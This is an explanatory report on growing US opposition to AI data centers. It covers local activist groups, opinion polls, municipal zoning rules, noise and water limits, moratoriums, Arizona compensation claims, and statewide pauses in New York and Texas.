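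Georgia still has its full exemption. In 2024, Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a bill to pause it, arguing that a pause would undermine investments companies had already made (The Albany Herald's *Kemp vetoes bill suspending data centers tax break*). In 2026, the Senate tried to stop new exemptions, but the House left the measure out of a larger tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*. Justice and Shepherd project that the exemption will cost the state $867 million in 2030.

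## Who the opponents are and how they organize

Opposition to a data center usually begins with a few neighbors. Data Center Watch describes these grassroots groups as small, with no legal structure, and says they organize through social media, online petitions and word of mouth. They have little money but often have some influence with local officials.

### How a local campaign works

Residents may first learn of a project from a planning agenda, a rezoning sign, or a landowner who mentions an offer. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in early 2026 some groups formed in response to rumors, before any developer had filed an application.

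Opponents often start a Facebook group next, since it is free and lets them post documents and meeting dates. Members can also use state open-records laws, which let anyone request officials' emails with a developer, letters to the water utility and draft agreements. In Georgia, an agency generally has three business days to produce the records or say when it will. Officials may withhold trade secrets, but even a partial reply can confirm a rumored project and give its acreage and a date.

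The most common tactic is to organize letters and public comments at government meetings. Most people at a crowded hearing may never get to speak, but officials can still see how many came. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the real estate company JLL, told Fortune that in seven or eight recent deals opponents had also gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs.

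If the vote goes against them, opponents can sue or try to replace the officials. Lawsuits are expensive, as the man in South Fulton found, so they are easier for established organizations with staff and money. Even a suit that is going badly can delay a project. In October 2024 a judge dismissed a suit against the Digital Gateway, a huge project in Prince William County, Virginia, but the plaintiffs appealed, and the project was still delayed the following March. Recalls, like the one in Cascade Locks, are cheaper but need many more people.

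It is often hard to tell how much a campaign contributed to a developer's withdrawal. Natelli Investments dropped its plan for a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but the company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction. Residents' pressure can lead to such changes and may have done so here, but the withdrawal alone doesn't show that it did.

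Groups that have already fought data centers advise those just starting. In Virginia, Elena Schlossberg's Coalition to Protect Prince William County joined with the Piedmont Environmental Council, the Sierra Club and others to form the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition. Schlossberg said they needed "a clearinghouse for all the information," according to Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025). By early 2025 the Reform Coalition was coordinating 41 organizations.

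### Two campaigns from start to result

In Seattle, organizing began before residents knew of any project there. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) reports that in the fall of 2025 the climate group 350 Seattle, Seattle Troublemakers and the local Democratic Socialists of America held panel discussions about data centers and the AI industry. The organizers expected to help towns in central Washington that already faced proposals.

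In April 2026, news broke that four companies were seeking permits for at least five large data centers in Seattle. One of them, from Digital Realty, would need a new six-story building downtown. By mid-June, Seattle had become the largest US city with a data center moratorium.

Engelfried credits months of local organizing for the city's action. The article appeared in Waging Nonviolence, which is sympathetic to protest movements, and the city had its own reasons to worry about five large new users of electricity. Still, the timing supports the organizers' account, because they already had an audience when the news broke and the city acted within about two months.

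In Peculiar, Missouri, a small town near Kansas City, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar campaigned against a single project, the Harper Road Technology Park proposed by Diode Ventures. The group objected to its appearance, its noise and its effect on property values. The pushback came in June 2024, and in August the town's Board of Aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning commission. On October 3 the commission announced an ordinance that would remove data centers from the zoning code two weeks later, which blocked the project. The dispute lasted about four months and ended without a lawsuit or an election.

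### Threats in Marietta

Members of Marietta's city council received threats days after they approved the data center off Delk Road in August 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city council members receive threats after approving controversial data center* (2026). The city said it was monitoring "threatening comments directed toward City leadership" on social media.

The threats did not reverse the vote, but the council did extend its moratorium after hearing from residents at a public meeting. Threats could make such meetings, which are already tense in many places, harder to hold. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Rogelberg that hearings get especially heated in rural communities, where residents have little experience with large data centers.

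### How many groups there are

Data Center Watch's counts show very fast growth that then almost stopped:

| Count | Groups | States |
|---|---|---|
| First report, research through March 2025 | 142 | 24 |
| End of 2025 | 396 | 42 |
| End of March 2026 | 833 | 49 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 843 | 49 |

The number of opposition groups rose by 437 in the first quarter of 2026, or almost five a day, and by ten in the second. Hawaii was the only state without a group, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

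The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that most places with a proposed data center already had a group. But Vila said new groups continued to emerge, so the net increase may also be small because other groups dissolved after winning or losing. People can also join existing groups without changing the count.

Data Center Watch counted more than 235,000 petition signatures in the first quarter. In the second, a single petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000. Signatures are a poor measure of local feeling because people anywhere can sign an online petition, but the increase suggests that interest had not stalled when the number of groups did.

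The tracker's broad definition of a group includes anyone organizing to block a data center or the power lines it needs, and anyone campaigning for stricter zoning, new regulations or taxes aimed at data centers. It also includes groups that work on related issues, such as opposing new power plants. A dozen neighbors with a Facebook page and a Sierra Club chapter with thousands of members each count as one group.

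Some of the early growth probably came from a wider search. The first report covered only the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft were planning or developing data centers of more than 50 MW. According to Exponent, the report's staff used large language models as well as human analysts, and language models make it easier to find small groups online. But a wider search can't easily explain why the total doubled in a single quarter. Virginia had 42 of the original 142 groups, and opposition has spread far beyond the state.

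### Help from national organizations

The local groups mostly came first. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which works to protect Southern forests, told Engelfried that the speed and scale of the proposals had caught many organizations "flat-footed," so communities had to do the first organizing themselves.

National groups have since joined the opposition. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups against unrestricted data center construction, and Food & Water Watch supported New York's moratorium bill. Some supporters of data centers claim that Chinese money funds the national groups, but experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence of Chinese interference.

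Much of the practical help is model rules. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, created the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* with organizers, advocates and policymakers. The toolkit covers local, state and federal policy and includes sample language that officials can adapt. This is useful in small towns, where a part-time attorney may never have written a rule for a data center.

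Local Progress, a network of local elected officials, adapted the toolkit into a shorter guide for its members, *No Buildout for Billionaires*. The guide addresses places with no data center yet, places whose laws predate hyperscale sites, and places facing an expansion of existing data centers. It also explains that speed matters because companies pursue several sites at once, knowing that some will fail, and can move on quickly if one town slows them down.

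The guide is written to persuade, so officials should check its claims before repeating them at a hearing. It says the promised economic benefits "rarely materialize," which is hard to reconcile with Loudoun County's tax revenue. It also says data centers are raising utility bills, without mentioning the evidence that they had not raised average retail rates by 2024. Its advice on permits and disclosure doesn't depend on either claim.

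### What the polls found

Gallup asked Americans from March 2 to 18, 2026, whether they favored or opposed building "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology." Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

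A University of Virginia survey of 3,200 people, its *Data Center Opinion Project*, used almost the same question and found about 65% opposed. Other polls in 2026 also found more opposition than support:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19. It found 61% opposed to new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March.
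- In a poll from August 28 to 31, nearly two-thirds opposed one in their community, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).
- On November 23, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition among voters at 57%.

These figures don't form a trend. In March, Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg found 49%, a 22-point gap that must come mostly from differences in method. Polls that make it easy to answer "not sure" find less opposition and less support, and only 3% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion. Changes within one pollster's series are more reliable, and Annenberg's 12-point rise in four months is large.

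*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center also found a shift when it asked whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for several things. Pew's most recent survey on this question covered 10,548 adults and ran from July 20 to August 9.

| Share who say data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
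| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Even after the shift, fewer than a quarter thought data centers were bad for local jobs or tax revenue. Most people have not rejected the industry's economic arguments, but more now worry about a data center's other effects.

Most people in both parties oppose local data centers, though Democrats feel more strongly. Gallup (2026) found opposition among 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans. The party gap was wider for strong opposition, at 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. Opposition varied little by income, education, or whether people lived in cities, suburbs or rural areas.

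Democrats and Republicans reach similar conclusions about data centers, but for different reasons. Vila told Rogelberg that environmental damage brings in Democrats, while Republicans complain about secrecy, property values, utility rates and the changing character of a place. A group can therefore recruit from both parties if it focuses on the one project.

Few people in these polls have firsthand experience with data centers. Only 8% of opponents live near one, according to an advisory firm's survey cited by Fortune (2026). CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports a June poll in which few people said they know a lot about data centers. The polls therefore mostly measure expectations, which could change when a company makes a specific offer. They are still useful to a council, because most people at a hearing on an area's first data center haven't lived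 near one either.

### Objections to a site and objections to AI

Some opponents object to a data center's local effects, such as its noise or water use, and might accept a different site or a better design. Others won't be satisfied by changes such as quieter fans because they object to AI itself. They fear for their jobs, distrust the companies or think the technology is dangerous.

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% each for water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons concerned AI. The figures total more than 100% because some people gave several reasons, so the share who mentioned AI can't be found by subtraction. Jones also doesn't give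 separate figures for AI concerns about jobs, company power and safety.

The Annenberg survey also suggests that growing fear of AI did not cause the rise in opposition to local data centers. Opposition rose by 12 points, while the share of people who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share would probably have grown too if people had become more afraid of AI. But many people already distrusted AI, and some may only recently have connected it with the data centers proposed near them.

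Opposition also extended beyond people's own neighborhoods. In the August 2026 YouGov poll, 51% said new data centers were bad for the country and only 20% said they were good for it. Dislike of AI and concern about the national power supply could explain this equally well. An earlier survey, cited in Data Center Watch's first report, found that most Americans supported building data centers in general, though the two polls may not be comparable.

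Testimony at hearings is even weaker evidence of why people object. A zoning board decides about land use, so someone who mainly fears losing a job to AI has good reason to talk about noise instead. National groups more openly combine local complaints with objections to AI itself. The Local Progress guide warns about utility bills and water, and about AI that replaces workers or helps police and immigration authorities with surveillance.

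Gallup's question mentions AI, so its results can't show how much of the opposition is to AI rather than to data centers in general. A pollster could measure this by asking a random half of the sample about a data center for ordinary online services instead, then comparing the two halves' answers. On the present evidence, concerns about resources and local life are the most common reasons for opposition. AI is also a reason, but a less common one.

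## Local rules, bans and pauses, from Scottsdale to Santa Fe County

Many local governments have started writing data center rules before anyone has asked to build a large one there. Scottsdale, Arizona, is one of them. The city has only two small data centers, both near the airport, and its current code neither defines data centers nor sets specific rules for them.

At a recent Scottsdale council meeting, Councilwoman Solange Whitehead cited "the noise, the water usage and the energy demands" as reasons to act, Focal News reported. Kevin Burke, the city's economic development director, thought a hyperscale project was unlikely because Scottsdale lacks the sites that other communities in the region have. Councilman Adam Kwasman asked colleagues to admit that "this is not an issue in Scottsdale" and called the discussion "grandstanding," but he supported the motion to have the city attorney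 explore regulations. Mayor Lisa Borowsky wanted the attorney to look at safeguards other communities use so the city would be ready for an application. The council has not set a date to discuss restrictions.

Kwasman was right that there was nothing to stop, but a shortage of big sites protects a city less than it used to. The developer Menlo Digital says it can supply more than 250 MW on 38 acres in the Ahwatukee area of Phoenix, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley panel backs ban on 'hyperscale' data centers, adds tougher reporting* (2026). That is more than the 200 MW Burke gave as the minimum for a new hyperscale site. If a city's code doesn't define data centers, staff may also have to treat one as whatever it most resembles, such as a warehouse.

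### Why Oro Valley didn't wait

Oro Valley, a town near Tucson, had received no requests for a hyperscale data center. But its staff told the planning commission that the code allowed data centers of any size in commercial and tech park zones, with no limits on energy, water or noise. If a project met the code, the town would legally have to approve it. A council that waits for the first application may therefore have no power to refuse it.

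On October 27, 2026, the commission voted 4-1 for a plan that would:

- ban data centers of 20 MW or more, unless the council rezoned the land for a specially planned development;
- require a conditional use permit for smaller ones;
- make operators report their energy and water use every year, with no end date.

The chair, Anna Clark, called an outright ban "a very, very bad idea" because local companies may need more computing capacity than a server closet can hold. Sandra Wilson, who cast the only vote against the plan, didn't see why the town should allow any standalone data centers, since they employ few people and take up commercial land.

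The council sided with Wilson the next day, voting 7-0 to remove all standalone data centers from the zoning code but keep server rooms that support an existing business. Mayor Joseph Winfield said the council had always intended to ban data centers first and study them afterward, according to Tucson Daily Brief, whose editor uses an AI model to draft meeting reports from transcripts.

Oro Valley also has less to gain than most places. It has no property tax, the source of most of Loudoun County's data center money. Council member-elect Rosa Dailey said the town would get only a temporary sales tax on construction and a 4% utility tax, its smallest source of revenue. Her description may understate what a very large site would pay. If a 200 MW site ran at full power all year, paid 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and owed the utility tax on all its electricity, the town would collect about $4.9 million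 a year. A 20 MW site would bring in about $490,000 on the same assumptions.

Elsewhere in Arizona, leaders in Peoria, outside Phoenix, agreed that the city should revise its roughly 20-year-old zoning rules for data centers, according to *Metro Phoenix city to tighten data center rules after 20 years* (Santa Cruz, 2026). Marana, northwest of Tucson, adopted its first data center ordinance in December 2024. The town manager says no other Arizona jurisdiction had passed one before receiving an application. The council approved plans for two hyperscale projects in January 2026.

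### Defining a data center

Most local rules need a size threshold so that they don't apply to every server room. Places have chosen very different ones:

| Place | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 1 MW | 18-month moratorium |
| Oro Valley commission's plan | 20 MW | Ban, with an exception |
| Tucson, Arizona | 20 MW or 25,000 square feet | Special zoning that the council must approve |
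| Durham County, North Carolina | 100,000 square feet | Nine-month moratorium |

Santa Fe County's first draft set a threshold of 100 MW. Commissioners cut it to 1 MW in response to public comments (Santa Fe County, 2026). Data centers like Scottsdale's, at 5 to 15 MW, would have been below the first threshold but above the second. Oro Valley's staff acknowledged that they had set their 20 MW figure "purely by judgment," though it matched Tucson's.

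A developer could try to stay under a power limit by splitting a campus into smaller projects. Oro Valley's commission anticipated this and would have counted the combined power of connected buildings and parcels. A speaker from the Coalition for Sonoran Desert Protection wanted the town to count later phases too.

Floor area is easier to measure than power, but it is an increasingly poor guide to how much power a data center uses. Menlo Digital's campus in Phoenix would cover about 1 million square feet, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Ahwatukee Residents File $11M Claim to Halt 1M-Square-Foot Data Center* (2026). At 250 MW, it would average 25 MW per 100,000 square feet. At that density, a building just small enough to escape the Durham County moratorium (Jones, 2026, *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*) could exceed Tucson's power limit. Tucson avoids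 this problem by applying its rules to any data center that exceeds either its floor-area or its power threshold, AZBEX reported. Its earlier draft covered only buildings over 50,000 square feet.

### Distance from homes

Tucson requires large data centers to have a setback, or minimum distance, of half a mile from any residential zone or school and 1,000 feet from commercial zones, according to Arizona Luminaria (2026). Oro Valley's commission proposed a setback of 250 feet from residential areas, the same distance the town requires for drive-throughs.

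Sound from a compact source would be about 20 decibels lower at half a mile than at 250 feet, or roughly a quarter as loud. The longer setback also rules out far more land. A circle with a half-mile radius covers about 500 acres, so in a built-up city a half-mile setback can come close to a ban.

The remaining land is often near people with less influence. Vivek Bharathan of the No Desert Data Center Coalition told Tucson's council that the permitted areas are mostly south of the city, where many residents are Latino or have low incomes, and called this environmental racism. Communities just outside the city limits could also get a data center nearby without their own officials having a vote on it.

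### Noise limits that measure the hum

Marana's council voted 5-1 on October 20 to tighten its noise rules, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds* (2026). It lowered the nighttime limit at the edge of nearby residential land from 55 to 50 A-weighted decibels. More importantly, it added C-weighted limits to cover low-frequency rumble. The 60-decibel hum in the earlier example would easily pass the new A-weighted limit, but it measures about 59 C-weighted decibels.

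The ordinance also blocks some ways around the limits. Developers must measure the existing noise for 24 hours and use the quietest hour as the baseline, so they can't pick the loudest part of the day. Backup generators are exempt from the limits during a "genuine and unforeseen" outage, but not when they are run to save money or to cope with a chronic shortage.

Enforcement is less certain. The town can withhold a permanent certificate of occupancy from a building that fails its first noise test, a serious threat to a company that has spent billions. The operator then submits noise studies annually for five years, and after that only when the town asks. Violations can bring fines, court orders or action against a business license. Patrick Cavanaugh, the only council member to vote no, regretted having supported the town's two hyperscale projects and worried that operators would treat the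 fines as a cost of doing business.

Tucson City Manager Tim Thomure told the council that the city isn't equipped to monitor whether data centers comply with its rules. He said it could develop that ability and might charge operators for the monitoring.

### Water limits

Oro Valley's commission would have barred data centers from using drinking water for cooling without council approval. Marana already refuses to supply its drinking water for that purpose, so builders must find their own source. This protects the town's system, but a builder may drill a well that could draw on the same groundwater as the neighbors' wells.

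A city can refuse service only from its own utilities. In 2025 Tucson voted not to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue, so the developer could not use the city's water utility, Tucson Water. A year later, residents complained to the council that contractors had taken the utility's water to the construction site without permission.

Officials also need a realistic estimate of how much water a data center would use. Oro Valley's staff assumed 72,000 gallons a day per megawatt, more than six times the rate for the evaporative system in the earlier 200 MW example. That figure is also physically implausible. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site needs to evaporate roughly 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, but the staff's figure works out to more than 11. A 20 MW data center would use about 230,000 gallons a day at the earlier rate,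 compared with 1.4 million at the staff's rate. A hyperscale site could still be too much for Oro Valley. Its water director said a single customer needing 2 million gallons a day would be "a lot" for a town that uses 4 million to 5 million in winter.

### Permits and bonds

Permits give officials the most flexibility by letting them judge each project separately. Mohave County, in northwestern Arizona, requires a special use permit even in designated industrial zones, according to Holland & Hart's *Data Centers in the Desert* (2026). Tucson goes further, requiring developers to obtain new zoning through neighborhood meetings, a public hearing and a council vote.

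In August 2026, the supervisors of Pinal County, Arizona, voted 4-1 against rezoning land for the La Osa project, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. The developer had already shrunk the plan from as many as 59 data center buildings to 11 and offered to cap its fresh water use at 600 acre-feet a year.

But how strict a permit system is depends on the officials who run it. Kevin Dahl, a Tucson council member, supported the city's new rules partly because the council could still refuse any project, and he guaranteed that the present members would reject a hyperscale one. A later council could approve one. His guarantee could also help a developer argue in court that the hearing was a formality.

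Bonds address a different risk, that a company will abandon its building. Marana now requires a financial guarantee before it issues any permits. The guarantee must cover the cost of dismantling the site plus 15%, and it stays in force if the property changes owners. The obligation to dismantle the site starts once it has been idle for 12 months or the operator says it will close, and removal must begin within 180 days.

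The rule's main gap is that it applies only when the whole site closes. An operator that keeps one building running can leave the others idle, subject only to the town's ordinary upkeep rules.

### Moratoriums

Santa Fe County's moratorium took effect on June 30, 2026, although the county had no pending proposals. KANW's *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center* (2026) reported that commissioners wanted to be "proactive" while staff wrote rules on water, energy and noise. The moratorium will expire at the end of 2027 unless the county extends or replaces it.

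Other places have chosen very different lengths:

- Harpersville, Alabama, stopped for six months.
- Palm Beach County, Florida, gave its officials a year to research and draft rules, according to Dorsainvil (2026), in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*.
- Hill County, Texas, also approved a one-year halt after several builders approached it within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).
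- Leon County, Florida, stopped taking large applications for 18 months, as Harter (2026), in *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*, reported.
- Independence County, Arkansas, chose a moratorium that runs through 2031.

About a year is a reasonable time to write an ordinance. Tucson took about that long, with four public meetings and an advisory committee. A halt of more than five years is much more like a ban, since few developers will hold an option on land for that long.

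Moratoriums also differ in what they stop. Imperial County, California, adopted a 45-day emergency measure and later extended it to a year. The county still accepts and processes applications and only withholds approval, according to inewsource (2026), so developers can have their paperwork ready when the halt ends. A moratorium that blocks applications altogether gives a county more control over what happens next, because no projects are waiting when it adopts new rules.

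Arizona makes moratoriums unusually hard to adopt. Under the Arizona Legislature's *11-833. Standards for enactment of moratorium; land development; limitations; definitions*, a county must give 30 days' notice, hold a hearing and justify the halt in writing. Unless the reason is a shortage of water, sewers or streets, the county must show a "compelling need," which the law defines as a clear and imminent danger to public health and safety. Some moratoriums are limited to 120 days, but the county can renew them after another hearing. A landowner has 30 days to challenge a moratorium in court.

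Supervisors in Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, voted 3-2 to have staff draft a data center moratorium, according to Arizona Luminaria. They narrowly passed the 120-day moratorium in September, citing public health and the need to revise the zoning code (Cree, 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*). It will expire in January 2027 unless renewed.

Refusing a permit that conflicts with a county's zoning is not a moratorium under the law. A county can therefore avoid the time limits on moratoriums by changing its zoning, but that may expose it to claims for compensation.

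### Projects that already have approval

New rules usually can't stop a project that has a vested right, meaning legal protection for development already under way. Under Arizona's moratorium law, a developer acquires that right by spending "substantial sums of money" under a permit or approval. Buying the land or paying an architect is not enough if the government hasn't approved anything.

In January 2026, Marana approved plans for two sites on Luckett Road. The plans included the noise limits in force at the time, so the projects are still allowed to produce up to 55 decibels at night, but the new dismantling rules will apply to them. Litigation has so far delayed the development.

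When Phoenix adopted stricter rules in July 2025, it exempted projects it had already approved, AZBEX reported. A group of Ahwatukee residents now says the city wrongly gave Menlo Digital's campus this exemption. In November 2026 they filed notice of an $11 million claim, with $1 million for lost property value and $10 million for continuing nuisances, and they want a judge to halt construction. Cities that deny such exemptions can also face claims from developers.

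### Proposition 207 and the claim against Marana

Arizona voters approved Proposition 207 in 2006. If a new land use law takes away something an owner was already allowed to do and lowers the property's market value, the government that passed the law must pay the difference. The Arizona Legislature's *12-1134. Diminution in value; just compensation* sets out the main conditions:

- The owner must have acquired the property before the law took effect.
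- The owner doesn't need to have applied to build anything.
- The government can avoid paying by repealing the law or agreeing not to enforce it on that property.
- The owner generally has three years to bring a case.

Refusing a rezoning, as Pinal County did, should be fairly safe under this law because the owner never had the right to build. Oro Valley took a bigger risk by removing a use that its code had allowed. But an owner there would have to show that the land was worth more because someone could have built a data center on it, which may be difficult in a town where nobody had asked to build a hyperscale one. Acting early also helps because the land's price is less likely to include hopes of a sale to a data center developer, and anyone who buys after the ban generally can't claim for it.

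Tucson's city attorney advised against both a ban and a moratorium because of the legal risk. Residents who want a ban point out that Proposition 207 exempts laws that protect public health and safety, including pollution controls, but the city would have to prove the exemption applies. On current evidence, that would be easier for limits on generator exhaust than for a ban on every large data center, since the case that data center noise makes people ill is still weak. In August the council told staff to keep looking into a ban.

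A large claim can put a lot of pressure on a small government like Marana's. On July 30, 2026, TMR Investors, which owns most of a 1,780-acre planned development in the town, demanded $350 million because of the 2024 data center rules. That is more than three times the $96 million Marana authorized in October to expand its sewage plant. Reports differ on whether the dispute has become a lawsuit. *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* (Cree, 2026) calls it a lawsuit, while AZPM's *Marana considers agreement with developer over $350 million data center claim* (2026) calls it a claim. The law lets an owner sue 90 days after making a claim, so TMR has been able to sue since late October.

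Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning* (2026) describes a proposed settlement in which TMR would drop its claim and the town would let it build a data center on up to 93 acres without a rezoning or the public hearings that go with one. Most of Marana's other rules would still apply as terms of the contract. TMR would also pay $4 million for public projects and give about 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery, but only if someone builds a data center.

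The agreement wouldn't cap groundwater pumping, but the operator would have to make up for what it pumped by delivering renewable water, handing over credits for stored water or paying $600 per acre-foot, a price that would rise over time. Council member Jackie McGuire objected that residents can't "drink dollars." At the initial price, a 200 MW site with evaporative cooling would pay about $1.5 million a year, a small amount for a project that might cost $2 billion.

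McGuire also called TMR's claim weak and said the $350 million figure was far out of line with what had been seen in Phoenix. If the claim concerns only the 93 acres in the settlement, it comes to about $3.8 million an acre. But even a weak claim is frightening if losing could cost the town several times the price of a sewage plant expansion, and settling would cost it no money up front. The settlement would, however, deprive residents of the hearing, their best chance to influence the project.

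The council split 3-3 on December 1 and agreed to take up the settlement again on December 15. One unresolved question is whether the developer would have to follow data center rules that Marana adopts later. Without a clause requiring this, the current terms would stay fixed for those 93 acres unless both sides agreed to change them. Under Proposition 207, a waiver also stays with the land, so if TMR sold the property, the buyer could still build without a rezoning.

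## Statewide pauses and state limits on local power

A town like Marana can make rules only for its own land, and a developer it turns away can try the next town. States have much broader powers:

- They can stop issuing permits everywhere. A data center with dozens of diesel generators generally needs a state air permit, and some also need state approval to take or discharge water. Without those permits, a rezoning isn't enough.
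- They can hold up grid connections. Texas has unusual freedom here because its main grid lies almost entirely inside the state, largely outside federal regulation.
- They can set electricity terms, such as the minimum payments in a large-load tariff.
- They can end tax exemptions, as several have begun to do.
- They can override local decisions, either to stop a project that a town wants or to allow one that it has refused.

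### New York's moratorium

New York has two versions of a moratorium, and only one is in force. On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop the state from issuing environmental permits for large new data centers for a year. The vote was 44-16 in the Senate and 102-39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

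In May, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" on data centers, saying she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. In July she announced a moratorium, then made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). She said the 30 pending applications and the size of the projects had helped convince her.

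Requests to connect data centers to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 GW as of May, including more than 8 GW requested in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. If the 30 applications are largely for the same projects, they average about 400 MW each, twice the size of Scottsdale's hypothetical hyperscale site.

Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14. It requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to pause discretionary permits, which it can refuse on the merits, for any data center able to use 50 MW or more. The pause also covers expansions. Applications the department declared complete before the signing can go ahead, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, among other purposes,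 according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

The order works only through state permits. A town board can still hold a hearing and approve a site, and construction could in principle start on a project that needs no discretionary state permit.

The order also requires the state to study the industry. It gave the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, 60 days to open a proceeding and take public comment, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). The department and the DEC must then write a generic environmental impact statement, which reviews a whole class of projects instead of a single one. Its subjects include the grid, water supply, air quality and the communities that host data centers.

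The pause ends when that study is finished. Hochul's office announced a moratorium of up to one year, but the order itself has no deadline (Phillips Lytle, 2026), so July 2027 is only a target.

| | Executive order | Legislature's act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since July 14 | Passed, but not signed |
| Smallest data center covered | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Main exemptions | Complete applications; certain uses, such as medical care | Projects already under construction; permit renewals |
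| Who leads the study | Department of Public Service | DEC |
| End of the pause | When the study is finished | After one year |

According to its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, the act would also create labor protections and new rate classes for electricity and water (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). These rules could matter more than the pause because they would still apply after it ended.

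The bill had not yet reached Hochul when Gonzalez spoke at a rally on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). A six-month delay isn't unusual in New York, where the legislature can hold a bill long after passing it and the governor's time to decide starts only on delivery. Both June votes were slightly above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but legislators would have to return and vote again, which they rarely do in New York.

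### The Texas audit and permit freeze

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires electricity customers using 75 MW or more to disclose information about their plans and to cut their power use in some circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection before any could move forward. ERCOT was considering more than 474 GW of connection requests, over five times its record demand, and about 90% of that was for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

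That comes to about 427 GW of data centers, nearly seven times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. Developers can't be planning to build most of it. An audit that removes duplicate and speculative requests would therefore help even people who want more data centers.

Developers have to tell the state:

- what tax breaks and other public money they receive or expect;
- how much power they will use and how much they will generate themselves;
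- how much water they need, where it will come from and how they will cool the building;
- what they will do about noise, lights, traffic and distance from neighbors;
- who owns and controls the project.

Residents elsewhere have struggled to get exactly this information, though it will help Texans only if the state publishes it.

The state may also have trouble enforcing some of these demands. At a legislative hearing on August 19, regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over community impacts and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Abbott threatened to deny a connection to any project that fails to comply, but this threat is much more credible when a developer hides its power needs than when its fans are too loud.

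The order first affected about 300 projects that ERCOT calls Batch Zero. ERCOT had planned to tell developers on August 7 how it had classified their projects, but it suspended the notices. These projects can't move forward until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The utility commission has let ERCOT keep processing applications in the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

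Many other projects fell outside the pause, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Some parts of Texas aren't on ERCOT's grid, including El Paso, where Meta is building a data center. A developer could also try to avoid the wait by generating its own power.

On September 21, Texas froze data center permits from its environmental agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. Because an on-site gas plant needs an air permit, the freeze affected projects that the grid audit had not covered.

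Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call a prolonged version of this freeze the biggest single risk to the US build-out. They had been much less worried about local moratoriums, but Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity they expect the country to add in 2028. A few months' delay in one state could therefore change the national total. How long the freeze lasts depends on what has to happen before permits resume:

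- If the state resumes soon after the audit, the freeze will have lasted about three months. Some projects can absorb that in their schedules.
- If it waits for the end of the next legislative session, on May 31, 2027, the freeze will last about eight months.
- If it waits for new laws to take effect in late summer, the freeze will last close to a year.

ERCOT aims to file its report on December 10. For permitting to resume, the governor must decide to restart it, and the Texas Water Development Board must also finish a review of water use. The agency would still have to approve each permit.

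### Maine, Oregon and the count of bills

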